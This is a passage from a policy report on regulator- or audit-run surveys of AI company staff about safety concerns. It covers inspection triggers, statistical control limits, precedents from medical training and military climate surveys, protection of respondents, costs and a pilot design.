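- a company has 10 working days to object to the release of a particular figure, must give reasons, and cannot block the rest;
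- a survey percentage is not in itself proof that a company broke the law.

The last point follows the BP panel, which said that its findings were not intended for use in legal proceedings. Unlike the panel's statement, a statute can bind a court.

### Who sees what, and when

The EU's code of practice also separates what regulators see from what the public sees. Companies that sign it give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safety measures. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for audits, in which boards, executives and sometimes regulators get full reports, and outsiders get summaries or redacted versions.

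The division is sensible, but under the code the company writes its own summary. The example company could truthfully say that most respondents had not held back a safety concern, while omitting that 60% of those who had a concern held one back. The statute should specify which survey figures are made public, and the regulator should publish them.

| Reader | What they receive | Time after the survey closes |
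|---|---|---|
| Regulator | All grouped results, and comments that respondents agreed to show inspectors | 6 weeks |
| Board | All grouped results, and summaries of comments | 6 weeks |
| Auditor | The same as the board | 6 weeks |
| Staff | The public figures, and core results for their own division if it has at least 100 respondents | 10 weeks |
| Public | Company-wide core results with ranges, the response rate and any company reply | 10 weeks |
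| Approved researchers | Individual answers, on the operator's computers | 12 months |

The four weeks between the first and second releases give the company time to correct factual errors and write its reply.

Staff will probably leak their division's results, so the operator should treat those results as public when it checks whether subtraction could reveal a smaller group's answers. At the example company, only model training and product engineering have at least 100 respondents. Anyone who obtained both divisions' results could work out that 44 of the remaining 146 respondents held back a concern, but not how many of the 44 were in the safety group.

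## Using the results to trigger inspections

Six weeks after each survey closes, the regulator will have grouped results for every company and must decide which to follow up. A trigger fixed in advance makes it harder to ignore a bad result from a favoured company or to single out a disliked one. But survey results are noisy, and many of the companies and teams that a trigger flags will have no serious problem. A trigger should therefore require the regulator to take a small first step, such as interviewing some staff. The regulator should need further evidence before starting a full inspection.

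### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | More than 25% of respondents held back a safety concern | Small groups cross the line by chance |
| Poor rank | The company is in the worst quarter | Some company is always in the worst quarter |
| Sharp decline | Many more respondents held back a concern than last year | A company that is bad every year never sets it off |
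| Gap between managers and staff | Managers say safety comes first and their staff disagree | Small groups have too few managers to compare |
| Specific events | Respondents report retaliation | Some reports will be mistakes |
| Low response rate | Fewer than half of staff respond | Staff may simply have been busy |

A fixed score is the easiest trigger to explain, but it is unfair to small groups. Suppose 20% of staff typically hold back a concern and the trigger is 25%. A typical team with 10 respondents would exceed the trigger in about a third of surveys, because three people are enough, while a typical company with 840 respondents would almost never exceed it.

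Ranking suits a regulator with thousands of sites and only a few inspectors, but it fails with a handful of companies. A rule that flags the bottom quarter of eight companies flags two every year. Those two would face questions even if the share of staff who held back a concern ranged from only 1% to 3% across the eight companies, and the other six would not be questioned even if it ranged from 60% to 80%.

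A decline is worth investigating if it is larger than chance would explain, which means about 20 percentage points for the example company's safety group and 4 for the whole company. A decline should never be the only trigger, because a company where half the staff hold back concerns every year would show none.

A gap between managers' and other staff's answers may mean that bad news isn't reaching senior leaders. Suppose 120 of the example company's 840 respondents are managers, and about 30% of all respondents give an unfavourable answer to a question. A gap of about 9 percentage points between managers and everyone else would then be unlikely to arise by chance. The safety group probably has fewer than 10 managers, which is too few for this comparison. A small gap is not reassuring, since both groups may be equally complacent.

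Some events are serious enough to follow up regardless of how common they are at other companies. If 17 of the 840 respondents (2%) say that someone treated them worse for raising a safety concern, the regulator should find out more. But it should not react to every "yes", because if 1% of respondents tick the wrong box, about eight people will report retaliation at a company where none took place. Mistakes at that rate would rarely produce 17 reports.

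### Calculating a control limit

Factories use control limits to distinguish a real fault from ordinary variation. A regulator could use the same method to adjust a fixed score for the size of the group:

limit = p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the expected share of unfavourable answers and n is the number of respondents. If a group's true share equals p, its result will exceed the limit by chance in about 2.5% of surveys.

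| | Whole company | Safety group |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 840 | 42 |
| Expected share who held back a concern | 20% | 20% |
| Control limit | 23% | 32% |
| Result | 30% | 30% |
| Flagged | Yes | No |

The safety group's result is as bad as the whole company's, but 42 people are too few to rule out chance. The rule would also often miss a real problem in a group this small. If the group's underlying share were 30%, its result would cross the limit in fewer than 40% of surveys. If the share were 40%, twice what was expected, the rule would still miss the problem about one time in seven.

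This is a serious weakness, because the safety group is the one inspectors most need to know about. The regulator could accept more false alarms for this group by replacing 1.96 with 1.28. The limit would fall to 28%, which is low enough to flag the group, and the false alarm rate would rise to roughly 10%. That is a good trade-off if a flag leads only to a few interviews.

In a large company the limit can be too strict, since a result of 23% is hardly worse than the expected 20%. The regulator could also require the result to exceed a level worth acting on, such as 25%. Teammates often witness the same event, so their answers are not independent. If this made 840 answers only as informative as 420 independent ones, the company's limit would rise to 24%, and the same adjustment would raise the safety group's limit to 37%. The trial round should give the regulator some idea of the size of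 this effect.

Choosing the expected share is harder than doing the arithmetic. If the regulator uses each year's industry average, it will miss a decline across the whole industry. It would do better to set the figure after the trial round and publish its reasons for any later change. The trial average might be alarming, so the regulator should also ask experienced engineers and inspectors what share they would consider acceptable.

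### How many flags are false

The 12 core questions and eight from a role module make 20, so eight companies would require 160 comparisons in each round. At an error rate of 2.5%, this would produce four false flags on average even if nothing were wrong. Using only four questions as triggers would reduce the average to 0.8. The obvious candidates are the questions about held-back concerns, skipped testing, pressure to soften findings and retaliation.

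The regulator could instead wait for two flags at the same company. If answers to the 20 questions were unrelated, about three of the eight companies would get at least one false flag, but on average fewer than one company would get two. In practice, an unhappy workforce tends to answer many questions negatively, so this safeguard would be weaker than calculated.

How far a regulator can rely on a flag also depends on how common serious problems are. Suppose the eight companies contain 100 units, such as divisions and large teams, and 10 of the units have a serious problem. If the trigger catches 70% of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 90, it flags 16 units, of which 7 have a serious problem.

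| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| No serious problem | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Only seven of the 16 flags, or 44%, are correct. If a stricter trigger caught half the serious problems and wrongly flagged 2% of the other units, about 74% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss five serious problems instead of three.

Checking flagged units through interviews before a full inspection is better than tightening the trigger. Suppose interviews confirm 80% of the real problems among the 16 flagged units and wrongly confirm 20% of the false alarms. The regulator would be left with an average of 5.6 real problems and 1.8 false alarms, so about 76% of full inspections would find something serious. The 80% and 20% rates are invented, because nobody has measured them at AI companies. The closest real figures come from medical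 training.

### Residency programmes in the United States

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits the programmes in which American doctors train after medical school. Its review committees examine data on every programme each year, including a survey of the trainees, and can order a site visit if something looks wrong. *Reasons for Data-Prompted Site Visits* (Caniano and colleagues, 2021) covers the 312 programmes, out of more than 12,000, that received such visits between January 2015 and March 2020.

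The trainee survey was the most common reason for a visit. The committees cited it for 180 of the 214 programmes visited once, and gave no other reason for 110. Trainees' ability to raise concerns without fear of intimidation or retaliation was a recurring problem, and an AI survey would also cover it.

The inspectors confirmed the committees' concerns at about 70% of the programmes visited once. For the 98 programmes visited repeatedly, the figure on the first visit was above 90%. The combined figure was about 77%, well above the 44% in the invented example. But the committees chose where to send inspectors using their judgement and other data, such as exam pass rates, as well as the survey. The inspectors also knew what they were looking for, and ACGME funded the study. The study included no visits to programmes with good data, so it can't be used to estimate how many problems the survey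 missed.

Among programmes visited once, the letter announcing the visit led 78% to make changes before the inspectors arrived, most often in areas where their survey results were poor. About 7% replaced their director after the letter, compared with 57% of the programmes visited repeatedly. The trainees may have wanted a new director, but some directors may have lost their jobs as scapegoats. An AI regulator should not close a case just because the company has replaced its head of safety.

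By March 2020 the committees had withdrawn accreditation, the most severe outcome, from only six of the 312 programmes. About three quarters had the normal status of continued accreditation.

ACGME doesn't judge a programme on one bad survey alone. The internal medicine committee first checks whether the flags reflect a real problem, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *ACGME Resident Survey FAQs*. In a programme with four trainees, for example, two unfavourable answers produce a rate of 50%. According to *ACGME Survey FAQs*, the committee also considers how many flags the programme has, whether other data agree and whether the same problems appeared in earlier years.

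### Trainee doctors in the United Kingdom

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, surveys doctors in training every year and uses a two-part rule to identify bad results. The GMC's *Education data tool help* explains that a group is a negative outlier only if its average score is in the bottom quarter and its 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the comparison group's. The GMC marks these results red, and marks a score pink if it is in the bottom quarter but the intervals overlap. It compares trainees with others in similar posts, so it compares cardiology trainees at one hospital trust with trainees in other medical posts, not with surgeons.

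With eight AI companies, a similar rule could flag two, one or none, which is clearly better than always flagging two. But it would still only compare companies with one another. If 60% of respondents at all eight companies held back a concern, no company would be an outlier. Conversely, Health Education England's *GMC Trainee Survey* points out that a group can be a negative outlier "without any negative responses" if everyone else's answers are better. An AI regulator should therefore judge companies against a fixed standard and use comparisons only as supporting evidence.

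The survey results were a starting point for local inquiries. Health Education England, which then oversaw medical training in England, told trainees in *GMC National Training Survey 2019* (2019) that it followed up outliers rapidly and investigated individual comments about patient safety or bullying. It asked for a response where the survey raised concerns, particularly if interviews, local surveys or local intelligence supported them. It could also investigate during a monitoring visit.

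More serious or persistent problems can go to the GMC itself. Its *Enhanced monitoring of issues in medical education and training* describes how the GMC then requires more frequent progress updates, can send a representative on a locally led visit, and publishes information about each case. If local efforts fail, the GMC may attach conditions to its approval of training posts and eventually withdraw approval. American states do not license frontier AI developers, so a state AI regulator would have no approval to withdraw and would need the power to order corrections instead.

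It is unclear how much the follow-up helps. The GMC's *NTS 2026 UK wide report* (2026) reported signs of improvement in trainees' confidence in raising concerns, but also that most changes since the previous year were small. A national trend also cannot show how much of any improvement is due to inspections rather than to other changes in British hospitals.

### American military bases

In 2021 the US military used a climate survey to choose which bases to visit. The Department of Defense's *2021 On-Site Installation Evaluation Report* says that 962,194 people at 1,367 installations took the survey. The department chose 18 sites with high risk scores and two with promising scores. Teams spent four days at each site examining how well it could prevent sexual assault, harassment and suicide, and concentrated on the units with the most extreme scores.

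The Department of Defense's *Installation Evaluation Methodology* describes how analysts ranked the bases. For each topic, they subtracted the share of unfavourable answers from the share of favourable ones, or the reverse if the topic was a risk. In one unit, 72.9% of answers indicated cohesion and 12.2% indicated a lack of it, so the unit scored 0.61. The analysts then averaged the unit scores at each base, giving more weight to units with more respondents, and ranked the bases on each topic. A base's overall risk score was the average of its percentile ranks on 11 risk topics.

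Averaging can hide a severe problem. If a base scored worse than 99% of the others for sexual harassment, but was at the 40th percentile on the other 10 topics, its overall score would be only 45. This is another reason for an AI regulator not to combine its questions into an overall score.

Because of quotas, inspectors also visited some sites without high risk scores. No Space Force base had a high score, but the department included one anyway, Vandenberg, which scored 39 out of 100.

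The teams' findings broadly matched the survey results at the extremes. The Kentucky National Guard, one of the two promising sites, had a cohesive and positive environment. At Naval Station Rota in Spain, the teams found that commanders put the mission ahead of sailors' wellbeing. But the teams knew which risks the survey had detected, and the department didn't choose any bases at random for comparison. The teams also found weaknesses in prevention at all 13 sites in the first group, including the other promising site.

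The visits found that sites with no prevention staff rated their own prevention work too highly, while sites with dedicated staff gave themselves low but accurate marks. A regulator should therefore take a bad survey result seriously even when the company's own review is very positive.

By 2023 the military was using a broader risk index to choose sites. The Department of Defense's *2023 On-Site Installation Evaluation Summary* (2023) explains that the index combined the climate survey with other information, including reports of sexual assault and suicide counts. The department had planned from the start to add more data, and the pandemic had delayed some of it, so the change doesn't show that the survey had failed. An AI regulator could similarly combine survey results with auditors' findings, incident reports and departures from safety teams. It should be careful about old data, though.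 Some of the figures in the 2023 index dated from 2018, and figures that old would be of little use in assessing a frontier AI developer.

Inspectors also need a consistent way to judge what they find. RAND's *Novel Methods to Assess the Military's Evolving Prevention Capabilities* describes how researchers developed measures in nine areas for the 2021 visits and tested them at the 20 sites. Without similar measures, an AI regulator could not tell whether a company was rated lower than another because it was worse or because its inspector was stricter.

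### Response rate floors

A low response rate may be a sign of fear, but it could also reflect a product launch or holiday during the survey. ACGME treats a low rate as a failing in itself. Programmes with four or more trainees must reach 70%, and smaller ones should reach 100%, according to ACGME's *A 70 percent response rate is required for all programs*. ACGME's *Resident/Fellow and Faculty Surveys* says that programmes below 70% are flagged as non-compliant and that the review committees may take further action. In a programme with three trainees, a single refusal can mean missing the standard, so trainees are not really free to refuse.

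British trainee doctors respond at even higher rates. The GMC's *National training survey 2016 key findings* (2016) reports a response rate of 98.7% for trainees, against 53.3% for the senior doctors who train them. Health Education England told trainees that completing the survey was a professional obligation, and gave the people in charge of their training the names of those who had not responded. A survey of AI developers' staff should not copy either practice, because staff must be free to refuse.

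The US military's approach is gentler. The Department of War's *Monitoring Response Rates and Survey Outreach* (2026), a guide from the renamed Department of Defense, says that a survey stays open for an extra week if fewer than 16 people or less than 30% of the unit have responded, and for a second extra week if responses are still too low. Participation is voluntary, but commanders can watch the response rate while the survey is open and offer the whole unit a reward, such as time off if 75% take part. Such a reward could turn colleagues against anyone who declines to take part.

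If the response rate for an AI survey is below 50%, the survey should automatically stay open for another week or two, and the operator should then follow up with a random sample of people who have not responded. If the rate is still below 50%, the regulator should interview some staff to find out why. The company should face no penalty unless it interfered, and its managers should not see response rates for individual teams while the survey is open.

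The regulator should also look for groups with much lower response rates than their colleagues. If 70% of the company responded but only 40% of the safety group did (24 of 60 people), the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the people who didn't respond may have been too busy, but others may not have felt safe enough to answer.

### A graded response

| Step | What the regulator does | What leads to it |
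|---|---|---|
| Questions to the company | Asks for an explanation and supporting records | Any trigger |
| Confidential interviews | Speaks to randomly chosen staff | Any trigger, at the same time as the questions |
| Document review | Examines test records, release approvals and internal reports | Interviews or other data support the survey result |
| Full inspection | Visits offices, examines systems and questions managers | Interviews and documents both point to a serious problem |
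| Required corrections | Orders changes, sets deadlines and checks the results | Inspectors confirm the problem |

The regulator should send its questions within two weeks of receiving the results and start the interviews within a month. If it waited for the company's reply before speaking to staff, managers would have time to agree on a story. The regulator should be able to skip steps if a comment or an interview reveals an imminent danger.

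The survey statute would have to grant the powers for these steps, because laws such as SB 53 penalize specific breaches, and a bad survey result isn't one. Existing audits could cover some of these steps. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic in-depth assessments of slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, with reviews after major releases and serious incidents. A bad survey result could bring forward the next in-depth assessment.

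Corrections should address what inspectors found, not the survey score. If testers ran out of time, the company might have to hire more of them or set a minimum testing period. An order to raise the share of favourable answers by 10 points would only encourage managers to coach their staff. Homewood and colleagues discuss delaying some development or deployment decisions until a company complies with the key parts of its safety framework. Such a delay could be justified once inspectors have confirmed that safety tests were skipped, but a survey result alone would be far too weak a basis for it.

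The company should have 20 working days to answer the regulator's first questions, and a further chance to correct errors before the regulator issues any order. It may have a good explanation, such as staff having misread a question or one cancelled project accounting for most of the unfavourable answers. The company should also be able to appeal against an order, but an urgent order should stay in force during the appeal.

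### Keeping an inquiry from exposing respondents

The regulator should ask how the company handles safety concerns and request records from several groups, including some with good results. It should never reveal which team's results triggered the inspection. A letter asking why 13 people in the safety group held back a concern could prompt managers to look for them. The company should have to preserve relevant records from the day the regulator's letter arrives.

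The regulator can choose interviewees at random from the staff list, so being interviewed reveals nothing about how someone answered the survey. It needs only a few interviews. If 18 of the 60 people in the safety group held back a concern, five random interviews within that group would have an 84% chance of including at least one of them, and 10 would have a 98% chance. Those people might still say nothing, but Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management.

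Interviews should take place away from the office or on a personal device, without the company's lawyers present. The company should not learn who took part. Interviewing a few people from other groups would also make it harder for the company to guess which team the regulator was interested in.

Interviewees need the same legal protection as survey respondents. Kodama and Chen quote the EU code of practice's useful definition of retaliation, which includes negative evaluations and a hostile work environment as well as dismissal and demotion. It covers people who give authorities information about systemic risks, but a survey statute should cover anyone who speaks to an inspector, even if the problem turns out to be minor.

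### Penalties for interference

The more a bad score hurts a developer, the more reason its managers and staff have to inflate the score. Trainee doctors have a similar incentive, because they could suffer if their programme lost its accreditation. ACGME shows its survey questions only to people taking the survey, which makes coaching harder, but this would not work for an AI survey whose core questions are public. Penalties should therefore be for interference, such as coaching or retaliation, and not for low scores. If a low score leads only to questions and interviews while coaching can lead to a large fine, a sensible manager will not interfere. Staff may still give overly favourable answers without any prompting, so good scores need checking too.

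### Random inspections

The regulator should also inspect some units that no trigger has flagged. In the example with 100 units, three of the 84 unflagged ones have a serious problem, and a regulator that visited only flagged units would miss them. It also could not tell whether its trigger worked better than choosing units at random, a comparison missing from both the ACGME and the military evidence.

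Random inspections are a slow way to find these problems. Ten inspections among the 84 unflagged units would have about a 32% chance of finding at least one of the three. Over several years, though, random inspections would show roughly how much the survey misses. They also give companies a reason to behave well even when their scores are good. Respondents get some extra protection too, because an inspected company could not be sure that its staff's answers had triggered the visit. To preserve that uncertainty, the regulator should use the same letter for random and triggered inspections.

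Cost need not rule out random inspections. The Department of Defense estimated that its 2023 report, which covered 13 sites and 12 ships, cost about $1.2 million, including staff time. Inspecting an AI company would probably cost more per visit, since the regulator would need people who can read test records and understand how the company trains its models. Two or three random inspections a year across the industry would be a reasonable start.

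Every year the regulator should publish how many flags the survey produced, how many led to interviews or inspections, and how often inspectors confirmed a serious problem. It should give the same figures for random inspections. If, after several years, triggered inspections have found serious problems no more often than random ones, the regulator should change the trigger or stop using it.

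## Two complete designs compared

Choices that look sensible one at a time can work badly together, so the table compares two complete designs, both illustrative. The audit-based survey adds a questionnaire to an audit the law already requires, while the regulator-run survey has its own statute.

| Choice | Audit-based survey | Regulator-run survey |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An amendment to a mandatory audit law | A separate statute, with details set by rule |
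| Who runs it | A survey firm the company picks from a state-approved list | The regulator, through a survey centre that holds the answers |
| Who pays | The company | All covered companies, through a levy |
| Who is invited | Staff within the scope of the audit | All staff in scope |
| Questions | A core set in the audit standard, plus the auditor's own | A core set fixed by rule, plus role modules |
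| Frequency | Every year | Every year, with a reserve power for extra rounds |
| Who sees results by group | The auditor and the board | The regulator, the board and the auditor |
| What the public sees | A short summary from the company | Company-wide figures under the company's name |
| What a poor result leads to | An audit finding | Questions and interviews, then an inspection if they support one |

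The audit-based design uses a separate survey firm because auditing and survey research take different skills. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors in Illinois will need technical expertise in AI safety, but that expertise would not help them write neutral survey questions. The state would also need a way to approve firms. California took a first step in September 2026, when its governor signed one bill on how outside organisations assess AI systems and another that creates a registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

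Approving survey firms would not by itself stop a company from picking the most lenient one on the list. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. Both rules would suit survey firms too.

### The example company under each design

Suppose the example company certifies a list of 1,200 staff under both designs, and the same 840 people give the same answers. The auditor can check the list more easily than the regulator can, because it is already examining the company's records. If the list left out 40 contractors who test models for weaknesses, an auditor looking at access logs would have a good chance of noticing, while the regulator would have to ask for the logs.

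After the survey closes, events might run as follows. The later dates are assumptions.

| Weeks after closing | Audit-based survey | Regulator-run survey |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Auditor and board receive group results | Regulator, board and auditor receive group results |
| 8 | Auditor compares them with test records | Regulator sends the company questions |
| 10 | Auditor interviews staff | Regulator starts interviews and publishes company-wide figures |
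| 12 | Auditor continues its work | Company's answers are due |
| 18 | Auditor delivers its report | Inspectors finish reviewing documents and start a full inspection |
| 22 | Company publishes a summary, and the state gets a redacted report | Inspection continues |
| 26 | State decides whether to open its own inquiry | Regulator can order corrections |
| 70 | Next audit report covers the repairs | Regulator has already checked them by its own deadline |

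The regulator's two-week deadline for sending questions is tight but looks achievable. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. However, the Office had known that date well in advance.

The auditor would probably learn the most about the safety group. It would see that 13 of the group's 42 respondents (31%) had held back a concern, and might find that the internal channel had received only two reports all year. It could then check test records to see whether a release had gone ahead before testers finished.

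But the auditor might not have to act on this, because a held-back concern does not in itself breach the company's framework. The audit standard should require a finding whenever a result crosses a set limit and the company's records do not explain it. Under the looser control limit of 28%, the safety group's result of 31% would require a finding.

The state would learn less than the auditor, and would learn it later. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a company redact trade secrets and other sensitive information from the auditor's report before the state sees it, and restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying. A survey clause should state that the results are not company material and that the survey firm must send them to the regulator unredacted. Otherwise the public might read only that arrangements for raising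 concerns "need improvement", and the state might not learn much more.

The regulator-run survey would flag the company immediately, because 30% is well above the company-wide limit of 23%. It could still fail to flag the safety group, whose 31% is just below the ordinary limit of 32% for a group that size. If the regulator then interviewed 10 people drawn at random from all 1,200 staff, the chance of including anyone from the safety group would be only about 40%. Reserving five of the 10 interviews for the group would probably be enough to reach someone who had held back a concern.

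The public would see the company's 30%, with its margin of error and the response rate, but no figure for the safety group.

Neither survey would report results for the release review team because it is too small, even though five of its six respondents held back a concern. An auditor or inspector might still hear about the problem in an interview. Both designs are far too slow for emergencies. Companies that have signed the EU code of practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to Kodama and Chen, and a survey cannot replace that duty.

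### Cost and staffing

A 15-minute survey of 1,200 people takes 300 staff hours if everyone answers, or 210 if 840 do. Even at $500 an hour, 300 hours would cost the company $150,000, or 0.03% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Finding records and answering follow-up questions would probably cost more than the survey.

Large official surveys are cheap per person. Bradford Teaching Hospitals, an English hospital trust, agreed to pay £31,450 before tax for three years of the mandatory NHS staff survey, according to a contract notice (Cabinet Office, 2025). With about 7,850 people to invite each year, each survey costs roughly £1.30 per person.

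The hospital trust, though, can rely on a national coordination centre to design the core questions, write the guidance and report the results. The centre's contract was worth up to £1.69 million over three years, or about £565,000 a year, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the British government's register of contracts. The supplier for the British civil service's survey received a contract worth £2.92 million over about six years, or £475,000 a year (Contracts Finder, 2020). That figure excludes the cost of the civil servants involved. The Cabinet Office's *Customer Project Specification* describes a central team that manages the contract and a survey manager in each participating organisation.

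An AI survey would have similar fixed costs to the NHS survey but far fewer people to spread them over. If six AI companies with 1,200 staff each shared the NHS coordination centre's yearly cost, each company would pay about £94,000, or £78 per person. An AI survey would cover fewer organisations but need stronger protection against identification. A reasonable guess is that the regulator-run version would cost a few hundred thousand pounds a year, before any inspections.

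The audit-based survey could cost more in total, because each company's firm would have to set up its own system. The United States may soon provide a comparison, since in June 2026 it ended its central survey of federal employees and told agencies to run their own. The Partnership for Public Service doubts that this will save money, because more than 70 agencies may now each need a contract (*OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency*, 2026).

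For the regulator, staff are a bigger constraint than the survey contract. Suppose the regulator covers six companies and, in a typical year, opens three inquiries that take 12 person-weeks each. One inquiry leads to a full inspection that takes 40 person-weeks, and the regulator also carries out two random inspections of the same size. Together these take 156 person-weeks, or between three and four full-time staff. With three more people to manage the contract, analyse results and handle legal disputes, the regulator would need six or seven staff. The audit-based survey might need only one or two, to approve firms and read six audit reports.

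Six or seven people would be a large commitment for any present AI regulator:

- The EU AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
- The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
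- The office's two enforcement units have 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.
- New York's governor announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office on September 21, 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

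The survey would occupy nearly a fifth of a 36-person unit. In New York it could easily have needed more people than the whole office had in September. Companies could pay for the extra staff, since the engrossed Illinois bill already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the act. Even with that money, it would take time to get inspectors who can read test records.

### Combinations that defeat themselves

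A company that runs its own survey should not appear in a public ranking based on it, because it could improve its rank through choices that readers would not notice. The example company could truthfully report that 252 of its 840 respondents had held back a concern (30%), or that 252 of its 1,200 staff had reported doing so (21%).

The new American system for federal employees carries a similar risk. *Measure What Matters*, from the government's personnel office (OPM), says the old survey's results had become "public fodder for the award of vanity metrics". OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* still tells agencies to run a survey every year, submit the data and post results publicly. The Partnership for Public Service objects that agencies can now choose their own methods and no longer have to publish their response rates. It also warns that leaders may be able to get individual answers more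 easily. The Partnership has a stake in the dispute, because it produces the "Best Places to Work" ranking that OPM was attacking, and its warnings are predictions. But they are plausible, and an AI company with a product to sell would have at least as much reason as a government agency to choose flattering methods.

Full anonymity rules out individual follow-up. If one-time tokens work as intended, the operator does not know whom to call about a puzzling answer, and if it does call someone, staff will learn that the promise of anonymity was false. This may frustrate auditors, since Brundage and colleagues want audit processes to be traceable. Auditors can solve this by using the survey to decide where to look, then tracing each finding to records and interviews.

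Triggers for individual teams have little effect if the operator has to withhold most teams' results. With a 70% response rate and a minimum of 10 respondents, a team needs about 15 members before its result appears. With the US military's minimum of 16, it needs 23. A manager could also split a team of 20 with 14 respondents into two teams of 10 with seven each, and neither would get a result. Lowering the minimum would make respondents easier to identify. It is better to set triggers for larger groups, fix those groups before the survey opens, and interview the small teams.

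### When each design makes sense

The audit-based survey suits a state that already requires audits but has few inspectors. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and amending its law would be simpler than creating a new regulatory programme. Companies may also resist this design less. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for common independent-assessment protocols and backed Californian bills on independent evaluation and auditor standards. The article notes that large developers already do most of what OpenAI proposed. Few of them publish what their staff think about safety, so their support might not extend to a survey.

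This design also needs several independent firms to choose from. Bradford's contract attracted only one bid, although every NHS trust in England needs a similar service. Six AI companies would be a much smaller market, and a state might end up with only one firm on its approved list.

The regulator-run survey is better where the regulator has its own inspectors and can order corrections, or where staff distrust the auditors their employer hires. The EU AI Office comes closest to having the necessary powers, since it can demand information and, if needed, access to models. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as significantly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

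A state could start with the audit-based survey and have the regulator take over once it has hired inspectors. The core questions and the definition of staff in scope should stay the same throughout, so that the regulator can compare its first round with earlier results.

### A one-year pilot

A pilot should include every covered company, because there are only about six, too few to leave any out. Its results should not lead to any ranking, penalty or order, except where they reveal an imminent danger. The first three months could be used to test the questions, the next two to check staff lists and run the survey, the following six weeks to process the answers, and the rest of the year for trial inspections.

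The pilot's most valuable experiment would test whether staff answer differently depending on who is asking. At each company, half the staff, chosen at random, would receive an invitation from an approved firm working with the auditor. The other half would receive one from the regulator's survey centre. The questions would be identical, and each invitation would have to state truthfully who would see the results. Colleagues will compare invitations, so the company should announce the experiment beforehand.

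If six companies like the example company took part, each version would have about 2,520 respondents. That would be enough to distinguish a difference of about 2.5 percentage points in the share who said they had held back a concern from chance. A higher share for one version would not prove that its respondents were more honest, but if that version also had a higher response rate, it would probably be the better choice.

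The pilot should also test the privacy protections. An independent team could try to identify respondents from the draft tables and comments, using the kind of information a manager would have. To avoid exposing anyone against their will, the team could look only for volunteers who had agreed to reveal their answers afterwards. If it identified even one, the operator should fix the weakness before the next round.

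Staff lists need a similar check against access logs. If more than 2% of the people who should be on a list are missing (24 at the example company), the regulator should find out why before relying on that company's response rate.

For the trial inspections, the regulator could choose six units with poor results and six at random, without telling the inspectors which were which. Two teams should rate some of the units independently, to check whether they agree. Twelve inspections would reveal practical problems, such as missing records, but could not show that the trigger works. If inspectors found serious problems in four of the six units with poor results and one of the six random ones, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still arise by chance about one time in eight.

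A pilot of the questionnaire alone can be cheap. The NHS paid £62,775 for a pilot staff survey in general practice that ran for less than four months in 2023, according to Contracts Finder (2023). A pilot that also included experiments and inspections at six AI companies would cost far more. After spending a year and a large budget on the pilot, the regulator will be under pressure to call it a success, so before the pilot starts it should publish which results would delay the full survey, such as a response rate below 50% at most companies.
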